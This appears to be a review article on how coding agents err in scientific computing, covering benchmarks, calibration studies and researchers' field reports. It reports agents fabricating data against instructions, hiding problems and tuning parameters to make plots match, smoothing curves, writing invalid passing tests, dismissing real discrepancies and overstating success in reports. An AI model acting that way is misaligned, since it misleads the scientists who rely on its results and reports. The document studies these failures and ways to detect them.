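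The testers also approved 16 wrong programs. Fifteen came from the two tasks in which the agents had to derive the Specht shape functions themselves. On the shape functions alone, each pairing succeeded only once in five trials. The other tasks produced one error in 150 trials. A separate tester therefore seems to work well when the models already know roughly how to solve a problem, but much less well when both lack the same specialised knowledge.

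This experiment can't isolate the effect of separating the roles. Hamdi and colleagues did not run Fable or Astra alone in SimpleAgent, so the comparison is with single replies. Some of the gain may come from running code, retaining the tests, or using more computation. The two models also come from different companies and may make different mistakes, a benefit that pairing two copies of one model would not provide. The researchers recommend comparing separate agents with a single agent on the same computing budget.

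*Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes a harness for scientists with a similar design. Its verifier starts with a fresh conversation and can use a different model from the agent that did the work. The harness is meant to catch faults such as the agent replacing the requested method with a simpler one without telling the user. Three case studies show that the approach is feasible, but they don't measure how many errors it prevents.

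### What it means to be confidently wrong

People often call these failures confident, which can mean that the agent submitted its work, wrote a reassuring report, or gave a high probability of being right. Only a stated probability can be compared directly with a success rate.

Submitting work is weak evidence that an agent is confident in it, because agents usually submit something. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted in only 70% of its runs but solved more tasks, 50% on average.

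On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted five patches and all five failed. The wrong patches for a task resembled one another far more than patches for different tasks did. Mehta interpreted this as the model repeating the same misreading. Patches for the same bug would tend to look alike anyway, so the comparison overstates the evidence for that interpretation. Even so, the similarity is a reason not to treat agreement between several runs of one model as an independent check. The benchmark's faulty tests may also explain some of the failures, especially on the eight tasks that no model solved.

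Simple instructions did little to prevent these errors. When Mehta told GPT-5 to state its understanding of the bug before editing, its success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%. When told to write a failing test first, it succeeded 44.0% of the time. Neither instruction corrects a misunderstanding of the bug, since the model can state the misunderstanding or base the test on it.

Final reports can also sound more certain than the work justifies. In *sudo L7* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 opened a report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known labelling problems remained. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found that an agent working with business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Invalid code produced error messages, but a breach of company policy did not, and a missing term in a simulation usually produces none either.

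### Stated probabilities and actual success

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results. For example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. After an agent wrote a patch, a second agent using the same model inspected it and estimated the probability that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run tests.

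| Model | Average stated probability | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Faults in the benchmark explain some of this gap but probably not all of it. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark's tasks are broken. Even if 30 of these 100 tasks were broken and each had rejected a correct patch, the success rates would rise only to 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the stated probabilities.

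The estimates were also poor at separating correct patches from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one wrong patch, GPT-5.2 Codex gave the correct one a higher probability about 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are uncertain enough that all three models could be no better than guessing.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs made it more cautious. The share of failed patches that it rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. One of these failed patches added a missing field to a library catalogue's search request. The standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the result, and gave it 25%.

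For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect patches by almost the same amount. The average estimate became more realistic, but a user would have been no better at choosing which patches to trust. The other two models lowered their estimates more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

*EET* (2026), which had models rate patches for SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 100, reports more favourable results. Patches rated above 90 passed 63.6–92.6% of the time, depending on the agent and model, while those rated below 40 passed 8.7–13.8% of the time. The ratings could help a user decide which patches to review first.

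Overconfidence also varies between models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its success. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task, while GPT-4o became substantially less so.

These studies mostly concern ordinary software, so their percentages do not carry over to a new simulation. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) has the most relevant finding for numerical work. It measured how well stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones, again on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On AppWorld, a set of tasks where failed runs look clean, the score averaged 0.72 across four models. A method that looked up how similar earlier tasks had turned out reached 0.86, but a scientist with a truly new equation would have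 few similar cases to look up.

### Finding a fault and finding its cause

Even when an agent correctly warns that code is faulty, its explanation may be wrong. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) collected 32 short programs that simulate heat, waves and fluid flow. They made a faulty copy of each that still ran, by reversing a sign, adding a term or disabling a step. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged each program first by reading it and then after up to six rounds of running or analysing it.

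Running the code made the verdicts more accurate, especially for the weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off gained 9.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 Flash with reasoning set to high was already right 93% of the time from reading the code alone, and gained 1.9 points.

Berman and colleagues then checked whether the agents had found the real faults. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, correctly called a program invalid, its explanation identified none of the real faults 31% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real fault in every such case. Another language model made these assessments. A human expert reviewed 20 of them and agreed with at least 90% of the model's answers on each question.

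In one fluid simulation, a sign was reversed in the formula for how the velocity changes over time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, run without reasoning, rightly rejected the program because it was producing invalid numbers. But it attributed the fault to the calculation of the shock wave's speed, which was correct. An agent that acted on this diagnosis would have changed a correct line and left the reversed sign in place.

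Faults that produce invalid numbers are relatively easy to notice, and these were small textbook programs. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the stronger model, made a mistake closer to a silent error on a wave simulation. The faulty copy included an erroneous extra force. The model ran the program, found that the saved values matched what it expected, and declared the simulation valid. Its comparison tested how the faulty program behaved but did not check whether the extra force belonged in the equation.

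## Tests inside scientific software and on published physics papers

An agent that repairs existing scientific software can often run tests that other people wrote instead of relying only on its own. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much passing such tests means. The benchmark has 119 tasks from 98 public repositories in 20 fields, of which chemistry and materials science are the largest. The programs average about 80,600 lines of code.

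### Tests the agent can see and tests it cannot

For each task, the agent receives the repository, a description of the problem, the scientific definitions it needs, and public tests that it can run any number of times. After it submits a patch, the evaluators run private tests in a separate container. These tests vary conditions such as data size, input order and boundary values. The agent solves the task only if its patch passes every private test.

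One task comes from nilearn, a brain-imaging library, and involves projecting an atlas of numbered brain regions onto the surface of the brain. If the software averages neighbouring values, which would be reasonable for temperatures, a point between regions 3 and 7 can get the number 5, which belongs to another region. The program still runs and draws a normal-looking map. The correct method takes the most common nearby number, but both methods give the same number deep inside a region, so a test that checks only points there won't detect the error.

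Claude Opus 5 had the best overall result, averaging 96.6% on the public tests and 75.1% on the private ones and fully solving 47.9% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed every public test on all 119 tasks but solved only 50 of them. All 69 of its wrong patches had therefore passed the public tests, so f in the checking formula was 1. The agent had probably kept revising its code until those tests passed.

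Many of the wrong patches were partly right, since DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 73.2% on the private tests. Some correct patches may also have failed. Xu and colleagues inspected every task by hand, but some earlier benchmarks had the same check, and their hidden tests were later found to reject good answers.

### Why integration was not the easiest work

The benchmark has three types of task. The 52 issue-driven tasks start from a confirmed bug, which the researchers describe only by a symptom, such as two calculations that should agree but do not. The 49 expert-exploratory tasks provide a scientific workflow that runs but gives a suspicious result, and the agent has to find out why. In the 18 engineering-integration tasks, the agent has to add a missing capability to a chain of modules that may run from loading the data to solving the equations.

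If integration were easy and science hard, agents should do best on the engineering-integration tasks. They did not:

| Agent | Issue-driven | Expert-exploratory | Engineering-integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.5% | 65.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 57.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 46.9% | 38.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 44.9% | 38.9% |
| All eight agents tested | 22% | 44% | 31% |

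The percentages for engineering-integration are imprecise because there were only 18 tasks, of which Opus 5 solved 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 8. All eight agents did better on expert-exploratory tasks than on issue-driven ones, so that difference is more reliable.

These results are consistent with the first part of the claim, because engineering-integration tasks differ from routine integration work. Several tasks in DESC, a program for fusion research, require the agent to carry the shape of a reactor wall through a plasma calculation to its energy results. Public programs contain few examples of that but many of replacing a date library. Both jobs are called "integration", so a user can't tell from the label whether a task will be easy for an agent.

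The high scores on expert-exploratory tasks are harder to explain. A running workflow with a visible anomaly lets an agent experiment, which fits the explanation that agents do better when they can check their work. But issue-driven tasks also come with scripts that reproduce the problem, and the two task types differ in their repositories and probably in their difficulty.

Xu and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by their main cause. Across all eight agents, 639 failures fell into four groups:

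- In 211 cases (33%), the repair was incomplete or did not fit the rest of the software. In a program for analysing brain chemistry, for example, a sign correction has to reach every route by which data enter, so fixing one route is not enough.
- In 177 cases (28%), the agent used a wrong or incomplete scientific concept, such as treating region numbers as quantities that can be averaged.
- In 153 cases (24%), the repair worked for the visible case but not for others. A cyclone program might work until a storm crosses the 180° meridian, where longitude jumps from +180 to −180.
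- In 98 cases (15%), the agent removed the visible symptom without finding its cause.

The largest group of failures would be familiar to any software engineer. Scientific software is therefore difficult partly because it is large and interconnected, not only because of the science. The boundaries between the groups are a matter of judgement. For example, a cyclone program that fails at the meridian could count as either an incomplete repair or a failure to generalise.

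### Adding scientific background

Xu and colleagues tested whether agents fail because requests omit scientific knowledge. They compared performance on 91 tasks with and without equations, expected properties, expert diagnoses and suggested repair strategies. Both versions included the definitions needed to make each task well posed.

DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 tasks with the background and 15 without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 8 tasks only with the background and 12 only without it, a split that chance alone would easily produce. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 9 only with it and 3 only without it, which is also weak evidence of an effect.

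Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's patches suggested that background can hurt, because the agent sometimes accepted the supplied explanation too early and stopped investigating the code. Background helped more in *SciCode-Verified*, where expert notes often contained the equations that the model had to program. An agent given a suggested diagnosis for an 80,000-line program still has to find the faulty code and repair everything that depends on it.

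Searching for outside knowledge had a larger effect in one experiment. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) included 178 dependency migrations and 72 repairs that required specialist knowledge from fields such as quantum physics and bioinformatics. For each migration, they installed the new version of a library and left the agent to adapt the old code. Three domain experts had to agree that each specialist repair needed domain knowledge.

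| Set-up | Dependency migrations | Specialist repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, standard instructions | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, told to use web search while coding | 48.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands, no search | 44.4% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands, with search | 47.2% | 43.1% |

All eight models run in OpenHands without search did better on migrations, by 2 to 13 percentage points. This agrees with the claim, but the gap is small, and even on migrations the models failed more often than they succeeded. With the search instructions in Codex, migrations had the lower success rate. Much of the specialist knowledge was evidently available online, and the agent had not searched for it enough.

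Search did not always help. In one case, an agent applied a pattern meant for a newer version of Django to a repository that used an older one. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current agents would probably score higher on both kinds of task.

### Scientific programs in daily use

Researchers at ByteDance and Princeton built *AInsteinBench* (2025) from six programs that scientists use every day. Most of its 244 tasks come from changes that the programs' maintainers accepted. In others, the researchers removed part of a module from the Einstein Toolkit, which simulates objects such as black holes, and had the agent rewrite the missing code. They then ran a simulation with the new code and compared the output with reference data.

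Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 44.0% of the tasks. It solved 67.6% of the tasks in Qiskit, a quantum computing library, but only 19.6% of those in RDKit, a chemistry library. Many RDKit tasks depend on the three-dimensional shape of a molecule, which the models handled poorly. The library has many users and public examples, so the frequency explanation does not easily account for the low score on RDKit tasks.

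Some failed programs were almost right. In one Einstein Toolkit task, the model omitted an absolute value and mishandled a limit as a variable approached zero. Correcting two lines made the simulation accurate. A Qiskit task was difficult because two different quantum operations, one the negative of the other, correspond to the same rotation in ordinary space. Code that converts an operation to a rotation and back can therefore return the wrong sign, even though each step looks correct.

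The ByteDance and Princeton researchers also found faults in the projects' own tests. Some tests accepted patches that did not fix the scientific problem. Others rejected valid patches, for instance because a patch needed more iterations than the test allowed. The researchers revised the faulty tests they found but did not expect to have caught them all.

### Reproducing a published paper

Scientists often reproduce a published result before building on it. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the same for 30 physics papers whose main results come from computation. The agent received the full paper and instructions about the required output, and had to write the program from scratch. Specialists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, so the evaluators could compare the agent's results with trusted numbers.

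The best agent was GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex. Its scores, averaged over three runs per paper, were:

| Part of the work | Score | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 78% | 5% |
| Correct code | 43% | 30% |
| Correct numerical results | 21% | 60% |
| Producing everything required | 92% | 5% |
| Total | 34% | |

A reproduction counted as complete only if all four scores exceeded 90%, and no agent achieved this on any paper. The agents scored 78% on the description of the method and 92% on the list of delivered files, so someone who looked only at those two might have trusted numerical results that were mostly wrong.

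Many of the faulty programs ran to the end. In a nuclear physics task, the agent was supposed to solve a set of equations in which the particles and the forces on them determine each other, but it solved a simpler equation with fixed forces. The total energies and sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, so checking the totals alone would not have exposed the substitution. The energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 million.

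Other errors came from mixing a paper's conventions with more common ones. One paper described quarks by their mass, but the agent switched to the hopping parameter κ that modern programs use. It then read the paper's symbol k as κ, although k stood for the tension of the field between quarks. The frequency explanation predicts this kind of mistake. Such mistakes were more likely because papers often leave out details such as starting values and stopping rules, and the agents filled the gaps with generic choices.

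In several tasks the agents also made up data. One began a simulation of interacting quantum particles but left out a main stage. It then drew the figures from exponential curves with constants it had typed in, although the instructions had forbidden this. Qiu and colleagues suggested that agents lose track of early instructions during long tasks. Invented data are worse than an honest mistake in the code because the files don't come from the stated calculation.

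The agents rarely traced suspicious results back to their cause. One program left out a step that recentres the data before a Fourier transform, so a laser pulse appeared 500 femtoseconds too early and the output window was almost empty, which would alert most physicists.

### Missing documentation and missing ideas

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, a system of cooperating agents for astrophysics, on 18 tasks. Fourteen used CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the early universe. The system scored 0.85 out of 1 with access to CAMB's documentation and about 0 without it. The most common failure was code that ran but gave plausible, inaccurate results.

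The documentation explained how to use the program but did not contain the answers. A user can supply such documentation in minutes, so this is an easy precaution for any rarely used library.

The other four tasks required judgement about what the data could show. One was to estimate the universe's expansion rate, H₀, from the apparent brightness of exploding stars. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and the predicted magnitude of each star is:

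m = M − 5 log₁₀ H₀ + (terms that do not depend on M or H₀)

M is the star's intrinsic magnitude. Raising H₀ by 10% and M by 0.21 leaves every predicted m unchanged, so the data cannot determine H₀ unless M is known from elsewhere. A standard fitting program will still print a value with error bars, which mostly reflect the limits the user set at the start. The right response is to report that these data cannot answer the question. On research tasks like this one, CMBAgent often gave physically inconsistent estimates without detecting the problem.

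Eulig (2026), in *Position*, separated the ability to carry out an analysis from the ability to think of it. Each agent had a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and had to find a way to tell two particles, muons and electrons, apart by when their light arrived. A good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about one nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons because they produce a sharp initial burst.

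Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received this formula, and all used it correctly. Another five received only the research question, and none found a measure that worked across the range of distances. Three of them computed the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. In their simulations, this separated the particles well at 10 metres, where the share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, but at 25 metres both averages were 0.51.

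The three agents' data showed that muons produce a sharper initial burst than electrons. Within one nanosecond of the first photon, the share at 10 metres was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Yet the agents explained their result by saying that electrons produce the sharper burst. They had found a real difference but misunderstood its cause, so they could not predict where it would disappear.

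Giving agents a checklist for challenging their conclusions did not solve the problem. All five agents that received it measured the share of early photons, but four used windows of at least 5 nanoseconds, which blurred the signal, and then abandoned the idea. Across the study, agents reached right-looking results through wrong reasoning in 4 of 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two other models. The abstract for *Position* on the conference website gives the second figure as 4 of 8, so these classifications depend partly on judgement.

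The study is small, but it shows a limit of the specification explanation. The agent succeeded when given the formula, but a scientist who already had the formula would not have needed to ask the question. Eulig proposed repeating the analysis under conditions the agent has not tried, a check that does not require knowing the answer. Running the simulation at 25 metres, for example, would have shown that the measure worked only at 10.

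### Forty-nine correct answers out of fifty

Recent results on well-defined calculations are much better. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web access, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46 correctly.

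Some of these were novel numerical problems. One concerned the Page time, a quantity from black-hole physics, for a system in four dimensions. The agent had to adapt equations from a published paper that had solved a similar system in five dimensions. The equations have no exact solution, so it also had to write a program that approximates the solution near points where they break down, then adjusts its starting values until the two ends match. A co-author of that paper needed about a day. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 got it right, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

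That mistake resembles the ones in the altered-rule experiments, where models defaulted to the common version of a task. Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem. With web access, it found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting data instead of the data in the request. Without web access, it used the right data.

The agents couldn't see the answers and had no hidden tests to check their work against. GPT-6 Astra's result therefore disproves the strongest form of the claim, that agents can't be trusted on any numerical problem without a familiar solution. It was also more reliable than some of the experts' answer keys. Graders first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions.

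The problems were new, but most contributors had altered a problem from one of their recent papers, so a method was public even though the answer was not. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so the difference between 49 and 46 may be chance. The only problem GPT-6 Astra missed, which no other agent solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Its wording was deliberately somewhat imprecise.

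Results from a second benchmark also show that models can now do such calculations. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), twelve models scored over 95% on calculations in quantum field theory, which describes elementary particles.

### Newer models or different tasks

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34% on whole papers in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on short calculations in October. Both the model and the task changed, so we can't tell from these two scores alone which change mattered more. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison by testing older and newer models on the same long projects.

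Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 projects. For each project, the agent receives a goal like one a supervisor might set and any data it needs, but no method. It has up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. A project passes only if the numbers are right and the paper meets the essential requirements. Another agent judges the paper using the physicists' criteria.

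Newer models did much better on these projects. Opus 5 got the numbers right in 20.2% of its attempts, and Opus 5.5, released two months later, in 45.8%. OpenAI's models improved from 19.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The *SWE-bench Science* scores come from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they are probably out of date.

The task still makes a large difference when the model stays the same:

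| Model | Short calculations solved | Long projects with correct numbers | Long projects passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 7.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 7.1% | 4.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's share of correct numbers was 59 percentage points lower on long projects than on short calculations. On the long projects, its share was 20 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The type of task therefore made a larger difference here than the model did, although one new generation of models closed a good part of the gap. The drop from the middle column to the last one mostly concerns the written paper, so it is weak evidence about coding.

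Faulty grading explains only a few percentage points of the failure rate. Physicists reviewed 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and found that 9 had been wrongly marked as failures, which raised its pass rate in that review from 14.9% to 20.2%. You et al. then corrected the faulty projects and repeated the affected runs. Grading errors can be much more common in other benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun et al. (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks and found that models scored close to the maximum on some of them.

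Numerical work alone can't explain the gap either, because several of the short problems also required numerical solvers.

Project length could account for much of this. Suppose a project needs n correct calculations, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole project is correct is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 15 calculations and 40% for 18, close to the results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An agent that rarely fails on short problems can therefore fail most long projects, even if no single step is especially hard. Real steps are not independent, though, and a good researcher later catches some early mistakes.

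The reviewers' findings suggest that length is only part of the explanation. They labelled the causes of 143 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra, sometimes giving several for one attempt. In 48% the agent had not reasoned rigorously enough, and in 34% it had shown poor judgement about what mattered, for example by missing the main source of error in an experiment. Misread or overlooked instructions contributed to 26%. Gaps in physics knowledge and errors in calculation were less common. In a typical lapse in rigour, the agent checked its result in a way that relied on the same wrong assumption, as agents also did in the finite element study.

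Some of these failures occur because the instructions are deliberately incomplete. Reviewers removed anything that a competent researcher would be expected to know or work out. If a physicist wrote down the method and the main sources of error, much of a project would become short calculations of the kind that GPT-6 Astra gets right. But working out the method and the sources of error was part of the original research, on which the physicists reported spending an average of about 270 days per project.

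## Reports from researchers who used agents on real projects

The agents in *FrontierPhysics* worked alone for up to ten hours per project. A researcher using an agent on a real project can watch it, add tests and reject its results, so published accounts of such work show how people found and dealt with errors.

In July 2026 OpenAI released *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues on eight scientific programming projects. Each team used Codex, Claude Code or both, and wrote its own account. Li and colleagues checked the accounts for consistency but did not reproduce every result. Several contributors work for OpenAI.

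| Project | What the agents did | What the team compared the result with |
|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Moved an immunology model from TensorFlow to PyTorch | The old version's predictions |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrote the RNA-sequencing program STAR in Rust | STAR's output for each fragment |
| RustQC | Combined 15 quality-control tools in one program | The output of the original tools |
| HelixForge | Moved the insertion of test mutations to graphics processors | The requested mutations and the older tool's results |
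| hifiasm | Sped up a genome assembler | The order of fragments in the original's assembly |
| cyvcf2 | Modernised the build system of a genetics library | The library's existing tests |
| bayesm | Rewrote a statistics package in Rust and added new methods | The original package, plus simulated data for the new methods |
| HI.SIM | Sped up a simulator of DNA sequencing | The original's exact output |

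All eight projects started from a working program, which most of the teams used as the reference implementation. The projects therefore resemble migrations more than novel numerical problems, although some teams also added new methods.

### RustQC and rustar-aligner

RNA sequencing produces millions of short fragments, and laboratories check their quality before analysing them. A popular pipeline, nf-core/rnaseq, ran these checks with 15 separate tools, each of which read the same large files. Philip Ewels, who first wrote the pipeline, had agents combine the tools into one program that reads the data once.

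On a dataset of 186 million reads, the original tools took 15 hours 34 minutes in total, and RustQC took 14 minutes 54 seconds. The total for the original tools assumes they run one after another. Even if they all ran at once, the slowest would take about 9 hours 45 minutes, or 39 times as long as RustQC.

Ewels checked the code by running the whole pipeline with the old tools and again with RustQC, rather than reviewing it line by line. An automatic comparison flagged any difference in a value, column, header or filename. He used real data from several organisms, because many unusual cases appeared only at realistic data volumes.

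The first version took days, but matching the original output took another month. The remaining errors were mostly small numerical and formatting differences, not crashes. The agent usually noticed these differences but called them "acceptable" or "scientifically valid". Some agents in the finite element study explained away evidence of an error in a similar way.

STAR works out where in the genome each RNA read came from. Its developers seem to have stopped maintaining it, so James Ferguson and colleagues had agents rewrite its more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ in Rust. The agents got stuck at about 90% agreement with STAR. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one often made the test results worse, and the agents then undid the fix. This can happen if a program wrongly adds 1 in one place and wrongly subtracts 1 in another, since correcting either mistake alone makes the answer wrong.

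The team solved this by letting the agent add debugging output to STAR itself. The agent could then follow single reads through both programs to the point where they diverged. The team also let the test scores fall temporarily while the agent worked through the bugs. One bug was a `>=` where STAR uses `>`, which matters only when two values are equal.

On 10,000 yeast reads, agreement with STAR was 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for paired reads, excluding cases where STAR's choice is random. At the paired rate, about 218,000 reads in a dataset of 186 million would differ.

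The comparison covered only five properties of each read. When the team ran rustar-aligner inside the nf-core pipeline, the pipeline's tests exposed errors outside those five. For example, the program had added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average. It had also dropped information that a later program needed to estimate how active each gene was.

### How bayesm's new methods went wrong

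Marketing researchers use the bayesm package to model how customers choose products. It draws random parameter values from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite the package in Rust. They mostly told it to "continue" and spent fewer than five hours guiding it.

Two correct programs will draw different random values, so Bai and Ho compared averages and accepted differences of up to 0.25 posterior standard deviations. The rewrite met this standard and ran 2.3 to 9.5 times as fast as the original on their main test.

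They then had agents add Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method that bayesm did not offer, and its variant NUTS. HMC moves through possible parameter values in steps, which should be large for parameters with a wide range of plausible values and small for those with a narrow range. The agents' code used one divided by the variance instead of the variance, so the step sizes were reversed.

The first test, on a model of customer choice, did not expose this because all the model's parameters had similar variances. The averages from HMC and NUTS were within 0.1 standard deviations of the reference, and NUTS produced useful draws 1.37 times as fast. If two parameters both have a variance of 4, for example, the code should scale both their steps by 4, but it scales them by 1/4. Both steps are too small by the same factor, so the automatic step-size adjustment makes up for it.

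If the variances are 4 and 1, the code uses 1/4 and 1, so the parameter that needs larger steps gets smaller ones. No overall adjustment can correct that. In a second model, one parameter had a range about nine times as wide as the others, and the sampler barely moved along it.

Standard convergence checks revealed the failure. In one run, 4,000 draws contained only as much information as 24 independent ones. Bai and Ho then plotted the scales the program had learned against the true variances, and every point lay on the curve for one divided by the variance.

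NUTS had another fault, in how it constructed its path through the parameter values. The comparison of averages missed it because it affected a covariance, which describes how parameters vary together. Bai and Ho found it with simulation-based calibration, a check that needs no reference program:

1. Pick a "true" parameter value at random from the model's prior, its assumptions before seeing any data.
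2. Simulate data using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Record where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws.

When the true value is ranked among 99 draws, it can take any of 100 ranks, and each rank should be equally common over many repetitions. If the draws tend to be too low, the true value will rank near the top too often. The covariance ranks showed this kind of tilt, which disappeared after the correction.

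The agents also reimplemented HART, an extension that uses decision trees to relate customers' preferences to their characteristics. The new version's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's. This doesn't show that the predictions nearly matched, because correlation doesn't change when every prediction is shifted or scaled by the same amount. For example, predictions exactly twice as large as the original's would have a correlation of 1 with them.

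Comparing the coefficients separately showed that 11 of the 14 averages were outside the tolerance. The original HART limits the trees' effect on each coefficient according to that coefficient's scale, but the agents used one fixed constant for all of them. The new version was also 3.6 times slower than the original because a routine rebuilt a large matrix at every step. After corrections it was 2.6 times faster, and all the corrected samplers passed simulation-based calibration.

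The checking explanation fits the faults in HMC and NUTS better than a shortage of public examples does. The agents could compare the basic rewrite with bayesm function by function, but they had no such reference for the new samplers. There is also plenty of public material about NUTS, because it is the default method in Stan, a popular statistics program.

Ferguson's work on svb, a data compression library, also suggests that novelty is not the main problem. The agent repeatedly wrote simplified, incorrect versions of standard parts, along with invalid tests that passed. Ferguson caught these by reading the code. But the agent implemented his new decoding method well once he had specified it.

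### HI.SIM, with almost no supervision

The HI.SIM project needed almost no human intervention after the first prompt. Andrew Ho asked GPT-5.2 to find ways to speed up the simulator, and the model's changes cut the running time by 23.72%. GPT-5.6 later cut the remaining time by 9.5%, for a total reduction of about 31%. Most of the changes were small, such as writing output in larger batches and no longer repeating the same division inside a loop.

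The agent built its own tests, but they were independent checks because the expected answers came from the original program, and the new output had to match them byte for byte. The remaining risk was that the agent had tested too few situations.

A faulty check can also lead agents to spoil correct work. In the HelixForge project, an audit reported an imbalance in the generated data, and the agents changed the program to remove it. The program had been correct, and the audit's sampling had created the imbalance. Similarly, models in the MOOSE experiment spoiled correct files to satisfy a list that contained errors.

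### The projects that nobody reports

The field report covers only completed projects, so, like the company reports on migrations, it has a strong selection effect and cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Its estimates of time saved also rely largely on the contributors' own judgement.

Two failures appear in the report only because later attempts succeeded. Ewels mentions short-lived, unsuccessful attempts at similar rewrites in 2025. That year, Sergey Feldman spent a week trying to move MHCflurry to PyTorch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. He made 200 commits, converted one component and gave up.

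Early in 2026, Claude Code and Codex completed the MHCflurry migration, changing nearly 10,000 lines. Feldman credits the newer models. But the later attempt also had a numerical standard for success and two agents reviewing each other's work, so comparing it with the earlier attempt does not show how much the models alone helped.

Case reports also undercount silent errors because they can include only errors that someone found. A team with weak tests may honestly report fewer errors than a team with strong tests.

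### A physicist checks Claude's work

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, supervised a calculation that had no finished program to compare with. *Vibe physics*, published on Anthropic's website in March 2026, describes how he used Claude Opus 4.5 to study the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the debris, and Schwartz wanted a formula that worked at the one point in its distribution where the standard approximations break down.

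One researcher chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and gave Claude only written instructions. Every leading model he tried had failed to write the whole paper from one prompt, so he had the models divide the work into 102 tasks. After three days Claude had a 20-page draft, which soon looked professional.

Schwartz then read it closely. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude admitted hiding the problem. It had adjusted parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. It had also left one source of uncertainty out of a plot because the effect seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

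The most serious error was in the formula that all the later results depended on. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm this, but Claude fixed the error after a short instruction that identified the wrong part and told it to derive that part from first principles.

He also had to tell Claude which standard checks to make, such as whether the new formula agreed with established results in the limits where both should hold. Each check took Claude about five minutes and exposed more bugs.

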